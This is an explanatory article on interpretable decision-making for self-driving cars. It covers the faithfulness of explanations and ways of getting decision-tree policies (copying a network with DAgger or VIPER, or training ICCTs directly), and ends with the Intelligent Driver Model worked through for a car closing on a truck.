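# Interpretable decision-making for autonomous driving: transparent policies and post-hoc explanations

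## What makes a driving decision interpretable

Interpretable decision-making in autonomous driving is the study of how people can understand why a self-driving car does what it does. Such a car observes the road with cameras and other sensors, and its software steers, accelerates and brakes. Much of that software now consists of deep neural networks, large mathematical functions whose numerical settings come from training on data. Engineers call such a network a black box because, even if it drives well, nobody can tell from those numbers why it braked at a given moment.

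Engineers can build the decision-making software so that people can read it, or they can let a black box decide and explain its choices afterwards. The literature calls both approaches "interpretable", although they give people quite different kinds of knowledge about the car.

### A car, a truck and the left lane

A car is travelling at 30 metres per second (108 km/h) in the right-hand lane of a motorway, 40 metres behind a truck travelling at 25 metres per second. The gap shrinks by 5 metres every second, so at these speeds the car would reach the truck in 8 seconds. A faster car is approaching from behind in the left lane.

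Braking at about 0.3 metres per second squared, which a passenger would barely notice, is just enough to slow the self-driving car to the truck's speed before they touch. Overtaking saves time, but its safety depends on how far back the other car is and how fast it is approaching. The self-driving car must choose between them, and someone may later want to know why it chose as it did.

### Which part of the software decides

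The traditional design is a chain of separate software modules, which *Learning hierarchical behavior and motion planning for autonomous driving* (2020) calls the most mature arrangement. Perception turns camera images, radar and lidar (laser distance measurements) into a list of objects, such as a truck 40 metres ahead moving at 25 metres per second and a car closing from behind on the left. Many systems then predict where each object will be over the next few seconds. The planner uses this information to choose the car's path and speed. Its output is a trajectory, the planned sequence of positions over the next few seconds. Finally, the controller converts the trajectory into steering, throttle and brake commands and corrects small deviations from it.

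The planner decides, for example, whether the car stays behind a truck or pulls out to pass, and the controller carries out that decision. A useful explanation of the decision has to include the planner's inputs, because they can be wrong. If perception missed a car in the left lane, pulling out might be the right choice given those inputs and still cause a crash.

Many newer systems are end-to-end, meaning that engineers train the whole path from sensors to driving output as one learned system. The survey *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Guan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) traces the appeal of this approach to weak connections between the parts of modular systems. A perception module may detect objects well and still discard information the planner needs. However, when a unified network fails, engineers may be unable to tell which internal component was responsible. End-to-end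 systems vary widely, and many still produce recognisable intermediate outputs, such as maps of occupied space or lists of objects.

Most of them also output a trajectory instead of raw steering commands. Guan and colleagues consider trajectories easier to inspect, because engineers can check whether they avoid collisions, are comfortable and stay on the road. These checks show whether a plan is acceptable, but not why the planner chose it.

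Companies disagree about how much to rely on end-to-end networks. Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026) lists Tesla, Wayve and Waabi among the companies developing them, while Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, says that pure end-to-end systems do not meet its safety standard. Waymo has moved from many specialised modules to a few large models. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI for Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes one component that quickly fuses sensor data and outputs explicit objects, and a slower vision-language model that handles complex scenes. According to Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026), a separate validation layer checks every proposed trajectory against physical limits and traffic law. This layer, which also uses AI, could block a lane change into the path of the faster car without revealing why the planner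 proposed it.

### Policies and how they learn

A policy is the rule or model that maps the car's information about the scene to its next action. It is written *a* = π(*s*), where *s* is the scene (here the two speeds, the 40-metre gap and the state of the left lane), *a* is the action and π is the policy. The definition covers a set of three written rules as well as a network with billions of parameters. A policy is transparent if a person can read and follow its own working parts.

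Imitation learning trains a policy to match the recorded decisions of an expert, either a human or another model, as closely as possible. Recordings of human driving are plentiful, and Guan and colleagues call imitation the dominant way to train end-to-end systems. Its known weakness is drift. A small error takes the car into a situation the expert rarely met, where the policy has few examples to copy, so the next error is larger. Careful drivers seldom end up five metres behind a truck at motorway speed, so their recordings contain little about how to get out of that position. The recordings also usually leave out the reasons for the driver's decisions.

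In reinforcement learning, the policy learns by trial and error, usually in a simulator. The designer writes a reward, such as points for progress and a large penalty for a collision, and training makes actions that lead to more reward more likely. *Towards Safer Autonomous Driving in an Open World* (2026) names imitation and reinforcement learning as the two most prominent end-to-end approaches. Guan and colleagues see reinforcement learning mainly as a complement to imitation, useful for teaching a policy to interact with traffic and recover from its own mistakes. The resulting policy is not necessarily readable, even though anyone can read the reward.

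In a closed-loop test, the car's actions change what it sees next. If the car pulls out in front of the faster car, the simulated driver behind it either brakes or fails to. In an open-loop test, engineers replay a recording and compare the planned trajectory with what the human driver did. Waymo likens this to stepping into a video replay, where the traffic moves but does not react to the car. Open-loop scores take little compute, but they can overrate a policy that mostly extends the car's present motion and makes little use of the camera images. Such a policy may closely match the recorded path behind the truck while hardly responding to the truck, which is a problem for any explanation of its decisions that cites the truck.

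### Three meanings of "interpretable"

In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Lipton (2016) complained that papers called models interpretable without defining the term, and distinguished several meanings of it. Three of these matter most for driving.

On the strictest meaning, a person could work through the whole policy by hand. Lipton's term for this is simulatability. Take this policy:

- If the car would reach the vehicle ahead in less than 10 seconds, check the left lane.
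- If no vehicle in the left lane is too close or closing too fast, change lane.
- Otherwise slow down.

With the truck 8 seconds away and a fast car closing on the left, anyone can work out that the self-driving car will slow down. In *ADRD*, Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2025) had a language model write similar driving rules and turn them into a decision tree, a branching series of questions that ends in an action.

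In a weaker sense, a policy is interpretable if each part makes sense by itself, which Lipton calls decomposability. For example, an engineer can understand the question "would the car reach the vehicle ahead in less than 10 seconds?" without seeing the rest of a decision tree. A tree with twenty levels of such questions can have more than a million endpoints, too many for anyone to hold in mind, but each decision passes through only twenty questions, which an engineer could follow. Lipton distinguishes the size of a model from the work needed to trace one of its decisions. Decomposability also requires inputs that people can understand, so even a short tree isn't decomposable if it tests unlabelled numbers from inside a neural network.

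Other policies are unreadable, but their outputs come with an explanation, such as a sentence, a highlighted image, or a similar past case. An explanation is post-hoc when it is produced by something other than the process that made the decision. Lipton observes that human explanations may well be post-hoc, since people may decide by one process and explain their decisions by another. Post-hoc explanations are attractive because engineers can keep their best-performing network.

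A model's type does not determine whether it is interpretable in these senses. Lipton argues that a deep enough decision tree or a long enough list of rules can be less transparent than a compact neural network. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026), a comparison of readable models, limits the depth of its standard decision trees so that a person can still work through them. Judging how interpretable a decision tree is therefore requires knowing how large it is and what it tests.

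### Faithful and plausible explanations

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) distinguish the faithfulness of an explanation from its plausibility in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*. An explanation is faithful if it accurately reflects the process that produced the decision, and plausible if people find it convincing. The paper is about language software, but its definitions also apply to driving.

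Suppose a policy slows the car whenever the gap ahead falls below 50 metres and makes no use of the left lane. As the car slows behind a truck, the screen reads "Slowing down: faster vehicle approaching on the left". The passenger sees the other vehicle and is satisfied. The explanation is plausible but unfaithful to how the policy made its decision. It is also dangerous, because it gives the passenger and the engineers reason to believe that the car checks for overtaking traffic. A counterfactual test, which changes one thing and checks whether the decision changes, can catch this error. Here, removing the vehicle on the left and keeping everything else the same does not change how the car slows.

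Ordinary training can produce such sentences without any intent to deceive. Jacovi and Goldberg give the example of a text generator trained on explanations written by people. It learns to write what people find sensible, but nothing in the training ties its words to the model's computation. Driving data can create this problem. Omeiza, Webb and colleagues (2021), in *Explanations in Autonomous Driving*, found that most of the datasets available for explanation contained video of the road but no record of the car's internal state. *NARRATE* (2026) improves the human explanations by collecting them, for 2,050 driving events, from the 35 experienced drivers and instructors who performed the manoeuvres. These are still the drivers' reasons, and a network that learns to write them may choose its own actions on a different basis. Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Reasoning-Action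 Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, and *CausalDriveBench* (2026) measured gaps between what current driving models write and what they do.

People cannot tell whether an explanation is faithful to the model by inspecting it. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that anyone who understood the model well enough to judge would not need the explanation. Showing that users perform better with explanations does not establish faithfulness either, because an unfaithful explanation can still be useful if it happens to look odd whenever the model is wrong.

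A related measure, fidelity, applies when engineers copy a black box into a simpler model. It is how often the copy makes the same decision as the original. High fidelity is useful, but two policies can agree for different reasons. A policy that slows because of the truck and one that slows because of the car on the left behave alike in this scene, and can be told apart only when the left lane is empty. Jacovi and Goldberg also doubt that any explanation simpler than the model can be perfectly faithful, and would rather ask how faithful it is and in which situations. That seems the right standard for driving, because an explanation that holds on motorways but fails at junctions is still useful to someone who knows where it fails.

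### Who asks, and what they ask

How faithful an explanation must be depends on who will rely on it. Omeiza and colleagues sort the people concerned into road users, technical staff, and regulators and insurers. Winfield, Booth and colleagues (2021), who describe a draft transparency standard for autonomous systems in *IEEE P7001*, also put lawyers and expert witnesses in a separate group. Six kinds of people who ask for explanations recur in work on driving.

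| Who asks | What they want to know | In the truck scene |
|---|---|---|
| Engineer | Which part of the software caused this, and what would fix it? | Did perception miss the car on the left, or did the planner ignore it? |
| Safety driver, who sits at the wheel during tests | What will the car do next, and when must I take over? | Is it about to pull out? |
| Passenger | Why did it do that, and was it appropriate? | Why are we slowing down? |
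| Crash investigator | What did the car detect, and which internal steps led to the crash? | Was the faster car in the planner's data when the lane change began? |
| Court | Did the decision meet the required standard, and who is responsible? | Would a careful driver have pulled out? |
| Regulator | Will the car decide acceptably in situations nobody has tested? | Does it always check the left lane before changing? |

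The questions differ in form as well as in subject. Omeiza and colleagues distinguish "why did you do X?" from "why did you not do Y?" and "what would you do if Z?" In 2021 they found that few driving studies dealt with the last two. Engineers and regulators need those two most, because they concern cases other than the one that happened.

An investigator needs more than the simplified answer that may satisfy a passenger. In a case devised by the International Telecommunication Union, the United Nations agency for communications technology, a self-driving car with nobody inside hits a girl called Molly as she crosses a road alone. There are no witnesses, so the main evidence is whatever the car recorded about what it detected and which rules it applied. A convincing but false explanation would mislead the inquiry. The standard IEEE 7001-2021 sets separate levels of transparency for groups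 such as passengers and investigators, from minimally acceptable to stringent, according to IEEE's *How To Make Autonomous Systems More Transparent and Trustworthy*.

### From readable to opaque

The available methods run from policies that people can read directly to black boxes that people can only probe from outside.

Decision trees and written rules are among the easiest driving policies to read. A person who traces the path through a tree is following the actual computation that produces the decision. This holds only from the planner's inputs onward. A condition such as "a vehicle is closing in the left lane" may be clear, but a neural network usually determines whether it is true.

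Engineers can also add a concept layer to a neural planner, in which each unit stands for a named idea, and make the rest of the planner use those units. MIT News' *System helps humans predict when self-driving cars will make mistakes* describes one such system, with concepts like "approaching stopped vehicle" and "close to cyclist". In the truck scene, a person could read that "slow vehicle ahead" was active, but they may not be able to see how the network arrived at that concept or weighed it against the others.

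Stated reasoning is easier to read but harder to rely on. A driving VLA (vision-language-action model) takes in camera images and produces both text and a trajectory, so it can write "slow truck ahead, left lane occupied, slowing down" before it outputs the plan. But the process connecting that text to the trajectory is hidden inside the model. Feng (2025), in *A Study on Explainable End-to-end Autonomous Driving*, built networks that output driving decisions and sentences together, and concluded that the sentences often fall short of revealing the network's internal processes.

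The most opaque approaches leave the black box unchanged and use a separate calculation to estimate which parts of the input influenced its decision. These estimates, called attributions, usually appear as a heat map over the camera image. A bright patch on a truck suggests that the truck influenced the decision, but does not show whether its distance, speed or brake lights mattered.

How easy an explanation is to understand is a poor guide to how faithful it is to the model. In *Explaining vision-based driving models*, Zablocki (2025) rated heat maps low on interpretability and models that explain themselves in language high, but considered neither faithful. Counterfactual explanations, which show the smallest meaningful change to the scene that would alter the decision, were rated middling on interpretability but faithful. Zablocki develops counterfactual methods, so the ratings are not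 neutral, but the reasoning behind them is sound because these explanations are at least based on observing how the model's decision responds to changes in the scene. Some researchers conclude that black boxes should not make high-stakes decisions at all. Jacovi and Goldberg caution that the claim that a model is "inherently interpretable" also needs testing.

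## Getting a decision tree that drives: copying a trained driver or training the tree itself

Decision trees are easy to read, but it is hard to get one that drives well. Engineers or a language model can write the tree, or an algorithm can learn it from driving. Learning algorithms either copy the decisions of a neural network that already drives well or train the tree itself by trial and error.

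### How a tree splits

Each test in a tree compares one feature, meaning a number that describes the scene, with a cutoff, and the result sends the scene down one of two branches. Every path ends in a leaf, which holds an action. To grow such a tree, an algorithm needs example scenes labelled with the right action. Here are six invented ones for the car behind the truck:

| Seconds until the car reaches the truck | Seconds until the car in the left lane draws level | Right action |
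|---|---|---|
| 20 | 3 | Keep speed |
| 15 | 12 | Keep speed |
| 8 | 3 | Slow down |
| 6 | 4 | Slow down |
| 9 | 10 | Change lane |
| 7 | 12 | Change lane |

CART, the standard tree-growing algorithm, tries every cutoff on every feature and keeps the split that leaves the actions in each group least mixed. A common measure of mixing is Gini impurity, the chance that two random draws from a group have different actions. For all six scenes together, it is 0.67.

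Suppose CART tests whether the truck is less than 10 seconds away. Both "keep speed" scenes go to one side, which has an impurity of 0. The two "slow down" and two "change lane" scenes go to the other, which has an impurity of 0.5. The average, weighted by group size, is 0.33. The best split on the left lane, at 7 seconds, gives an average of 0.44 because a "keep speed" scene remains on each side. CART therefore splits on the truck first. Among the other four scenes, the 7-second test on the left lane separates the actions perfectly. The original scene, with the truck 8 seconds away and a fast car closing on the left, ends at "slow down".

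Any cutoff between 9 and 15 seconds would have divided these six scenes equally well. Unless someone supplies an example from that range, the algorithm's arbitrary choice of cutoff determines what the car does when the truck is 12 seconds away.

Gini impurity also treats all disagreements alike, which suits named manoeuvres better than degrees of acceleration. Bewley, Lawry and Richards (2020), in *Modelling Agent Policies with Interpretable Imitation Learning*, use a more general measure:

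*I* = Σ *P*(*a*) *P*(*a*′) ℓ(*a*, *a*′)

Here *P*(*a*) is the share of scenes in the group with action *a*, the sum runs over all pairs of actions, and ℓ is the penalty for confusing the two actions in a pair. If there are five acceleration levels and the penalty is the difference between levels, an even mix of levels 1 and 2 has an impurity of 0.5. An even mix of levels 1 and 5 has an impurity of 2, so the algorithm prioritizes separating hard braking from hard acceleration.

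### Why recordings are not enough

Reinforcement learning usually improves a network through many tiny adjustments, each in the direction that raises the reward. This doesn't work on an ordinary tree, because moving a cutoff slightly usually changes no decisions. Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018), in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, show how much this matters on a standard exercise, balancing a pole on a moving cart. An older method that retrains a tree throughout reinforcement learning scored 104 out of 200 after 200,000 practice runs. A tree copied from a neural network scored 200 with a single test and two leaves, so the older method had failed to find a tiny tree that could do the task.

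Researchers call the network in this arrangement the teacher and the tree the student. The simplest way to copy is to let the teacher drive, record each scene with the chosen action, and run CART on the recordings. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, explain how badly this can go. Suppose the student disagrees with the teacher in a fraction ε of the scenes the teacher meets, and each step of driving costs between 0 and 1. Over *T* steps, the student's total cost *J*(π) satisfies

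*J*(π) ≤ *J*(π\*) + *T*²ε

where *J*(π\*) is the teacher's cost. One factor of *T* is there because the student has *T* chances to make its first mistake. The other comes from drift, since after that mistake the student may go wrong at every remaining step.

One minute of driving at ten decisions per second gives *T* = 600. If a student disagrees with its teacher once in 1,000 scenes and each error stays isolated, the expected extra cost over that minute is 0.6. The bound allows up to 600² × 0.001 = 360, more than half of the worst possible total. Most drives would go far better, but Ross and colleagues point to problems in which the cost does grow with the square of the number of steps.

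Their remedy is DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation. It collects scenes while the student drives:

1. The teacher drives, and the algorithm trains a first student on the recordings.
2. The student drives, and for every scene it reaches, the teacher supplies the action it would have taken.
3. The algorithm adds these scenes to all the earlier ones and trains a new student on the whole collection.
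4. After many rounds of steps 2 and 3, the algorithm keeps the student that performs best in validation.

If an early student drifts to within five metres of the truck, later students have examples of how a skilled driver gets out of that position. A neural teacher can label any number of such scenes, but a person would have to judge thousands of situations that someone else's driving created.

With DAgger, the bound becomes

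*J*(π) ≤ *J*(π\*) + *uT*ε + a constant

Here ε is the disagreement in scenes that the students themselves reach, and *u* is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the teacher takes over immediately. If *u* is 5, the same minute of driving allows an extra cost of about 3, plus the constant. This linear growth depends on mistakes being recoverable. If pulling out in front of the faster car causes a crash that no teacher can undo, *u* can be as large as *T*, and the bound is quadratic again. More data also doesn't help if the student is too simple. For example, a tree with three leaves cannot match a teacher that distinguishes twenty kinds of scene.

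Ross and colleagues tested DAgger on a racing game in which the kart could fall off the track. The student, a linear formula that turned pixel colours into a steering angle, learned from a human driver. When it trained only on the driver's laps, more laps did not improve it, because the laps were all very similar and contained few recoveries. With DAgger and one lap of training per round, the kart almost never fell after 5 rounds and never fell after 15, so the earlier failures came from the training examples rather than the formula.

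### Concentrating on the scenes that matter

DAgger weights every scene equally, so a tree may use many of its tests to copy the teacher's choices where they hardly matter, such as whether to keep its speed or slow a little on an empty road. VIPER, the method of Bastani and colleagues, gives more weight to scenes in which a wrong action has worse consequences.

It relies on the action values of reinforcement learning. *Q*(*s*, *a*) is the total future reward to expect if the car takes action *a* in scene *s* and the teacher drives from then on, and *V*(*s*) is the value of the teacher's own choice. The weight of a scene is

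*w*(*s*) = *V*(*s*) − min *Q*(*s*, *a*)

which, for a teacher that picks the best action, is the gap between the best and the worst. Here are two scenes with invented values:

| Scene | Keep speed | Slow down | Change lane | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing ahead for 20 seconds, left lane empty | 100 | 97 | 98 | 100 − 97 = 3 |
| Truck 8 seconds ahead, fast car closing on the left | 85 | 90 | 10 | 90 − 10 = 80 |

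Before each run of CART, VIPER samples a new training set from the collected scenes in proportion to these weights, so each draw is about 27 times as likely to pick the truck scene as the empty road. The rest of the procedure follows DAgger.

The weight is a crude measure of danger. In the truck scene, keeping speed for one more step loses 5 points and changing lane loses 80, but the tree receives the same penalty for either mistake. The values also combine danger with delay in one number. In *How to Learn from Risk*, Schmidt, Rietsch and colleagues (2022) address that problem with a reinforcement learning method that estimates an action's risk separately from its usefulness.

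Bastani and colleagues also show that a copy with high fidelity can still perform badly. In their example, the teacher walks left along a corridor and turns off at one spot to collect a reward. A policy that always goes left agrees with the teacher everywhere except at that spot but earns nothing, while one that always goes right disagrees almost everywhere but finds a reward nearly as large at the other end. Similarly, a tree that copies 99.9% of a driver's decisions may still miss the one that prevents a crash.

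In their main test, the teacher was a network that played the video game Pong perfectly. The trees received seven numbers, such as the ball's position and speed. VIPER's smallest perfect tree had 769 nodes (tests and leaves together), compared with 7,967 for plain DAgger. To score 20 out of 21, the trees needed 127 and 3,459 nodes, respectively. The weighting clearly removes much unnecessary detail, but it has no guarantee for trees. Bastani and colleagues prove that it improves on DAgger's bound for other kinds of student, but the proof relies on a mathematical property that trees lack.

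*Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes* (2023) shows that VIPER's trees do not achieve the best possible trade-off between size and performance. *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) argues that nobody can work through VIPER's deeper trees by hand, and lists VIPER among the methods that need a fixed set of actions. VIPER needs one because its weight compares every action to find the worst. It therefore suits a planner that chooses between "slow down" and "change lane", but not one that outputs an exact steering angle.

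### Letting the algorithm find the features

In the examples so far, somebody has already chosen useful features. Bewley and colleagues leave most of that choice to the algorithm. They start with eight elementary operations, such as reading a vehicle's speed, finding the next vehicle ahead, and subtracting one speed from another. Nesting these operations up to six levels deep produces 308 candidate features, each with a meaning that a person can trace. In the truck scene, the features include the 40-metre gap and the 5-metre-per-second difference in speed. CART grows an oversized tree from the candidates, and pruning reduces it to a series of smaller trees.

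The choice of operations still limits what the tree can express. Division is not among the eight, so the algorithm could not have divided the gap by the closing speed to get the 8 seconds that remain before the car reaches the truck. Without that feature, the tree would need a whole branch of separate tests to approximate "less than 10 seconds", such as whether the gap is below 20 metres at a closing speed of 2 metres per second or below 50 metres at 5.

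The experiment used a simulator with 11 cars on five tracks and 125,000 labelled scenes. The teachers were two hand-written policies. One was a tree with 39 leaves, and the other included a feedback formula that no finite tree can reproduce exactly. Even the most heavily pruned trees matched their teachers on more than 90% of decisions. For the policy with the feedback formula, the match rate levelled off at about 97.5%.

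Bewley and colleagues then let the trees drive. Across a wide range of pruning levels, copies of the hand-written tree averaged one or two failures in 100 runs, counting both collisions and traffic jams. Copies of the other policy averaged three or four, so most disagreements must have been harmless. But trees that used generic features, such as the distance and direction of nearby vehicles, could not drive acceptably, because those features included nothing about junctions. Trees trained only on the smallest track did badly on other tracks, because it had not produced enough different arrangements of cars. People had written both teachers, so the experiment does not show how well the method copies a neural network.

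### What a proof about a tree covers

Decision trees suit safety work partly because engineers can prove how they will behave. Each leaf covers a region of inputs with straight boundaries, and the policy follows one simple rule within that region. A solver can therefore check a finite number of regions instead of every possible scene.

Bastani and colleagues used a solver to check a 31-node decision tree copied from a neural network that played a simplified Pong. The tree played perfectly in tests, but the solver found a case in which the ball starts near the edge of the screen and the paddle swings back and forth and may miss it. The neural network did not make this mistake, so the copying had introduced it. The researchers could see which part of the tree was responsible. They added one condition at the top, ran the solver again, and proved in under five seconds that the repaired tree never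 loses. A copied driving policy could have a similar error, passing all its tests but failing in a rare arrangement of cars that nobody has tried.

In *Can you trust your autonomous car?*, Schmidt, Kontes and colleagues (2021) applied this approach to driving. They trained a network by reinforcement learning with added safety distances, then extracted a decision tree with a procedure designed to preserve safety. The tree was safer than the network, so a copied policy can also avoid some of its teacher's faults. They proved that the learned and extracted policy avoids all catastrophic events under linearised dynamics.

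Linearised dynamics are a simplification in which a change in steering or braking always produces a proportional change in the car's motion. Real cars behave roughly like this in gentle driving, but in an emergency the tyres may reach the limit of their grip, and the response is then no longer proportional. The proof therefore applies least well when a crash is most likely. The pole-balancing proof of Bastani and colleagues is similarly limited because it uses a linear approximation and covers only the first ten time steps. Both proofs also assume that the policy's inputs are correct, so neither covers a car that perception failed to detect.

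Safety proofs now exist for neural controllers as well as trees. Prebet, Teuber and Platzer (2025), in *Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X*, proved that a highway car with a neural controller never collides with its neighbours in their formal model, however long the trip and even if its reaction time varies. Trees have been much quicker to check. In 2018 Bastani and colleagues measured how far the inputs could change at five points in Pong before the decision changed. Checking the tree took under three seconds per point. For a neural network, four points took between 12 seconds and 11 minutes, and the fifth had not finished after an hour. Even so, the highway result means that an engineer who only wants a guarantee may not need a readable policy, although such a proof does not explain individual decisions, such as why the car stayed behind a truck.

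### Training the tree itself

Paleja, Niu and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Interpretable, High-Performing Policies for Autonomous Driving*, train decision trees directly by reinforcement learning, without copying a trained driver. Their Interpretable Continuous Control Trees (ICCTs) output continuous commands such as acceleration and steering angle.

Since small changes to an ordinary cutoff usually have no effect, training begins with soft splits. A soft split replaces the yes-or-no result with a number between 0 and 1:

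*y* = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(*w*·*x* − *b*)))

Here *x* is the list of features, *w* holds a weight for each, *b* sets the cutoff, and α controls how sharply *y* changes near it. For example, a single test might check whether the truck is less than 10 seconds away, with α set to 1. When the truck is 8 seconds away, *y* is 0.88. Moving the cutoff to 10.1 seconds raises *y* to 0.89. This alters the car's behaviour slightly, so the training algorithm can calculate whether the change raises or lowers the reward.

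A tree of soft splits is not readable, because every test mixes all the features and every leaf contributes to every action. Earlier researchers hardened the tree after training, by keeping only the feature with the largest weight in each test and rounding *y* to 0 or 1. The hardened tree can behave quite differently from the trained one.

ICCTs harden the splits at every step of training instead. Paleja and colleagues give an example in which two features have values of 2 and 3 and weights of 2 and 1, and *b* is 1. The procedure drops the feature with the smaller weight, which leaves 2 × 2 − 1 = 3. The formula turns this into 0.95, which rounds to a "yes". The resulting test is whether the first feature exceeds 0.5. The car acts on this hard result, but the algorithm adjusts the weights as if the split were still soft, which is called the straight-through trick. This makes the adjustments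 approximate, but it lets engineers deploy the same hard tree that earned the reward during training.

The leaves of an ICCT are also more flexible than those of an ordinary tree, because each can hold a short formula instead of a fixed action. With a fixed action, the car would brake equally hard whether it was closing on the truck at 5 metres per second or at 1. With the formula "acceleration = −0.2 × closing speed", it brakes at 1 metre per second squared when the closing speed is 5 metres per second, and more gently as the closing speed falls. Paleja and colleagues call these formulas sparse linear controllers, because each uses only a few features. Adding features makes the formulas harder to read but can improve performance. In a simulated moon landing with eight leaves, the average score rose from 190 with one feature per leaf to 258 with two and 301 with all eight, where 200 counts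 as a successful landing.

### How the two routes compare

Paleja and colleagues tested ICCTs in six simulated tasks. Two were standard exercises, pole balancing and the moon landing. The other four involved driving:

- In lane-keeping, the policy steers along a curving lane and earns up to one point per step for staying in the centre.
- In the single-lane ring, it controls the acceleration of one car among 21 simulated human drivers.
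- In the multi-lane ring, it also changes lanes.
- In the figure-8, it shares a road that crosses itself with 13 other cars.

In the rings and the figure-8, the reward depends on how closely the average speed of all the traffic matches a target, and a collision ends the run. These tasks mainly measure how well one car smooths the traffic around it.

The study includes trees made by both routes. The table gives average rewards over five training runs. Scores are comparable only within a column.

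| Policy | Lane-keeping | Single-lane ring | Multi-lane ring | Figure-8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tree copied from recordings | −359 | 123.2 | 503 | 831 |
| Tree copied with DAgger | 395 | 121.5 | 1,249 | 1,114 |
| Soft tree before hardening | 465 | 120.9 | 1,248 | 1,033 |
| The same tree hardened after training | −43,526 | 68.1 | 665 | 323 |
| ICCT with fixed actions at the leaves | 374 | 120.5 | 1,272 | 1,004 |
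| ICCT with two features per leaf | 459 | 121.9 | 1,280 | 1,089 |
| Largest neural network, the teacher for the copies | 478 | 121.7 | 1,012 | 1,104 |

Hardening a soft decision tree after training makes it readable but ruins its performance in every driving task. The soft tree keeps its lane well, while the hardened tree leaves it almost immediately. The two behave so differently that reading the hardened tree does not explain how the soft one drives.

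Copying from recordings also fails in lane-keeping, even with a 256-leaf tree. The DAgger copy had only 16 leaves and did far better, because it had learned from the student's own mistakes. Ross and colleagues predicted this pattern, and a larger tree does not prevent it. On the single-lane ring, however, plain copying did as well as any other method.

The choice between DAgger copies and ICCTs is much closer than the headline figures suggest. When both kinds of tree have fixed actions at the leaves, and so are equally readable, the DAgger copy has the higher average in three of the four driving tasks, although the lane-keeping difference is well within the variation between runs. ICCTs do better in lane-keeping only when their leaves hold formulas. Copied trees can also use formulas, as Bastani and colleagues did in one of their pole-balancing trees. The results therefore support putting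 formulas at the leaves more strongly than they support training without a teacher. The comparison also omits VIPER, the most obvious competitor for tasks with a fixed list of actions.

Paleja and colleagues report that ICCTs match or outperform the alternatives by up to 33%. The 33% gain comes from the multi-lane ring and is relative to the average of three neural networks, two of which varied widely between training runs. The gain over the best of the three, which scored 1,240, is about 3%. The paper also reports that ICCTs have 300 to 600 times fewer parameters, the numbers set by training. That comparison is with the largest network, which had 83,458 parameters, while the ICCTs had between 141 and 269. The best network on the ring had only 3,266, about 16 times as many as the two-feature ICCT. It is still impressive that a tree with 16 leaves, in which every decision passes through four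 tests, drives as well as these networks.

Paleja and colleagues also ran an ICCT on physical robots. Fourteen small robot cars drove a figure-8 in the Robotarium, a laboratory that researchers can use remotely. The tree controlled one car while a screen highlighted the active path through the tree. The demonstration showed that the policy can run on real hardware with a live display of its reasoning. They left testing whether people understand the display to a planned user study. *Interpretable Reinforcement Learning for Robotics and Continuous Control* (2023), an extended account of the method, adds that engineers can verify such trees quickly, which could make safety guarantees possible.

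Paleja and colleagues also object that a copied tree only approximates the network. This is more serious when the network keeps driving and the tree serves as a post-hoc explanation, because the tree then wrongly explains every decision on which the two disagree. If the tree drives, any difference from the network affects only performance. In the copying studies above, the tree drove at least during testing, which is the stronger use.

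Copying suits a team that already has a good neural driver that can label scenes on request, and the team can try many tree sizes without retraining the driver. Direct training needs no teacher and avoids copying errors, but the team must set the size of the tree and the number of features per leaf in advance. Paleja and colleagues acknowledge that both are difficult to choose and sketch a procedure for growing the tree during use.

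### Trees that explain only the safety limits

Trees can also be used to explain a safety component while a neural network does the driving. In *Explainably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Rieder, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) use them to explain a shield, a separate component that blocks the network's dangerous actions. To build the shield, an algorithm uses a simplified model of the world to calculate the risk of each action in each state. Risk here means the probability of breaking a safety rule within a set number of steps, even if the car behaves as safely as possible after that action. The shield blocks actions whose risk exceeds a threshold chosen by the user.

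Shields are usually enormous lookup tables. A single tree for the whole table also becomes too large to read, because it must specify every permitted action in every state instead of one chosen action. Rieder and colleagues divide the explanation into three levels. In their example, a vehicle is 4 metres from an obstacle and an operator wants to know why it may not keep its speed:

1. A general tree classifies the situation as critical, meaning that some actions are too risky, because the distance is between 3 and 10 metres.
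2. A smaller tree for this kind of situation shows that only braking is safe, because the distance is below 5 metres.
3. A tree of consequences shows that after one more step at this speed the gap would be 2 metres, and even braking would then end in a collision.

In their experiments, these trees were several orders of magnitude smaller than the original shield. The network can remain as large as its task requires, so all of driving doesn't have to fit into one readable tree, but the tree also explains less. In the motorway scene, it could show why the shield blocked a lane change into the path of the faster car. If the shield permitted both slowing down and keeping speed, the reason for choosing one over the other would still be inside the network.

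## Writing the driving rules, by hand or with a language model

Engineers can also write a policy directly instead of training it or extracting it from a network. Recent benchmarks give less support than one might expect to the usual objection that hand-written rules cannot cope with real traffic. Since 2025, researchers have also had language models write the rules.

### A formula for following the truck

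The Intelligent Driver Model (IDM), published in 2000, calculates how hard a car should accelerate or brake behind another vehicle. Treiber, Hennecke and Helbing, in *Congested Traffic States in Empirical Observations and Microscopic Simulations*, used it to reproduce traffic jams on German motorways. Its inputs are the car's speed *v*, the gap *s* to the vehicle ahead, and the speed Δ*v* at which the gap is closing:

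acceleration = *a* [1 − (*v*/*v*₀)⁴ − (*s*\*/*s*)²]

*s*\* = *s*₀ + *vT* + *v*Δ*v* / (2√(*ab*))

Here *s*\* is the gap the driver would like to have. The other letters are settings, for which typical values are:

- *v*₀, the preferred speed on an empty road: 33.3 metres per second (120 km/h)
- *T*, the preferred time gap: 1.6 seconds
- *s*₀, the gap in standing traffic: 2 metres
- *a*, the maximum acceleration: 0.73 metres per second squared
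- *b*, comfortable braking: 1.67 metres per second squared

In the truck scene, *v* is 30, Δ*v* is 5 and *s* is 40. The desired gap is 2 + 48 + 68 = 118 metres, almost three times the real one. The acceleration is therefore 0.73 × (1 − 0.66 − 8.69), or about −6.1 metres per second squared. That is very hard braking, about twenty times the 0.3 needed to avoid contact if the truck kept its speed.

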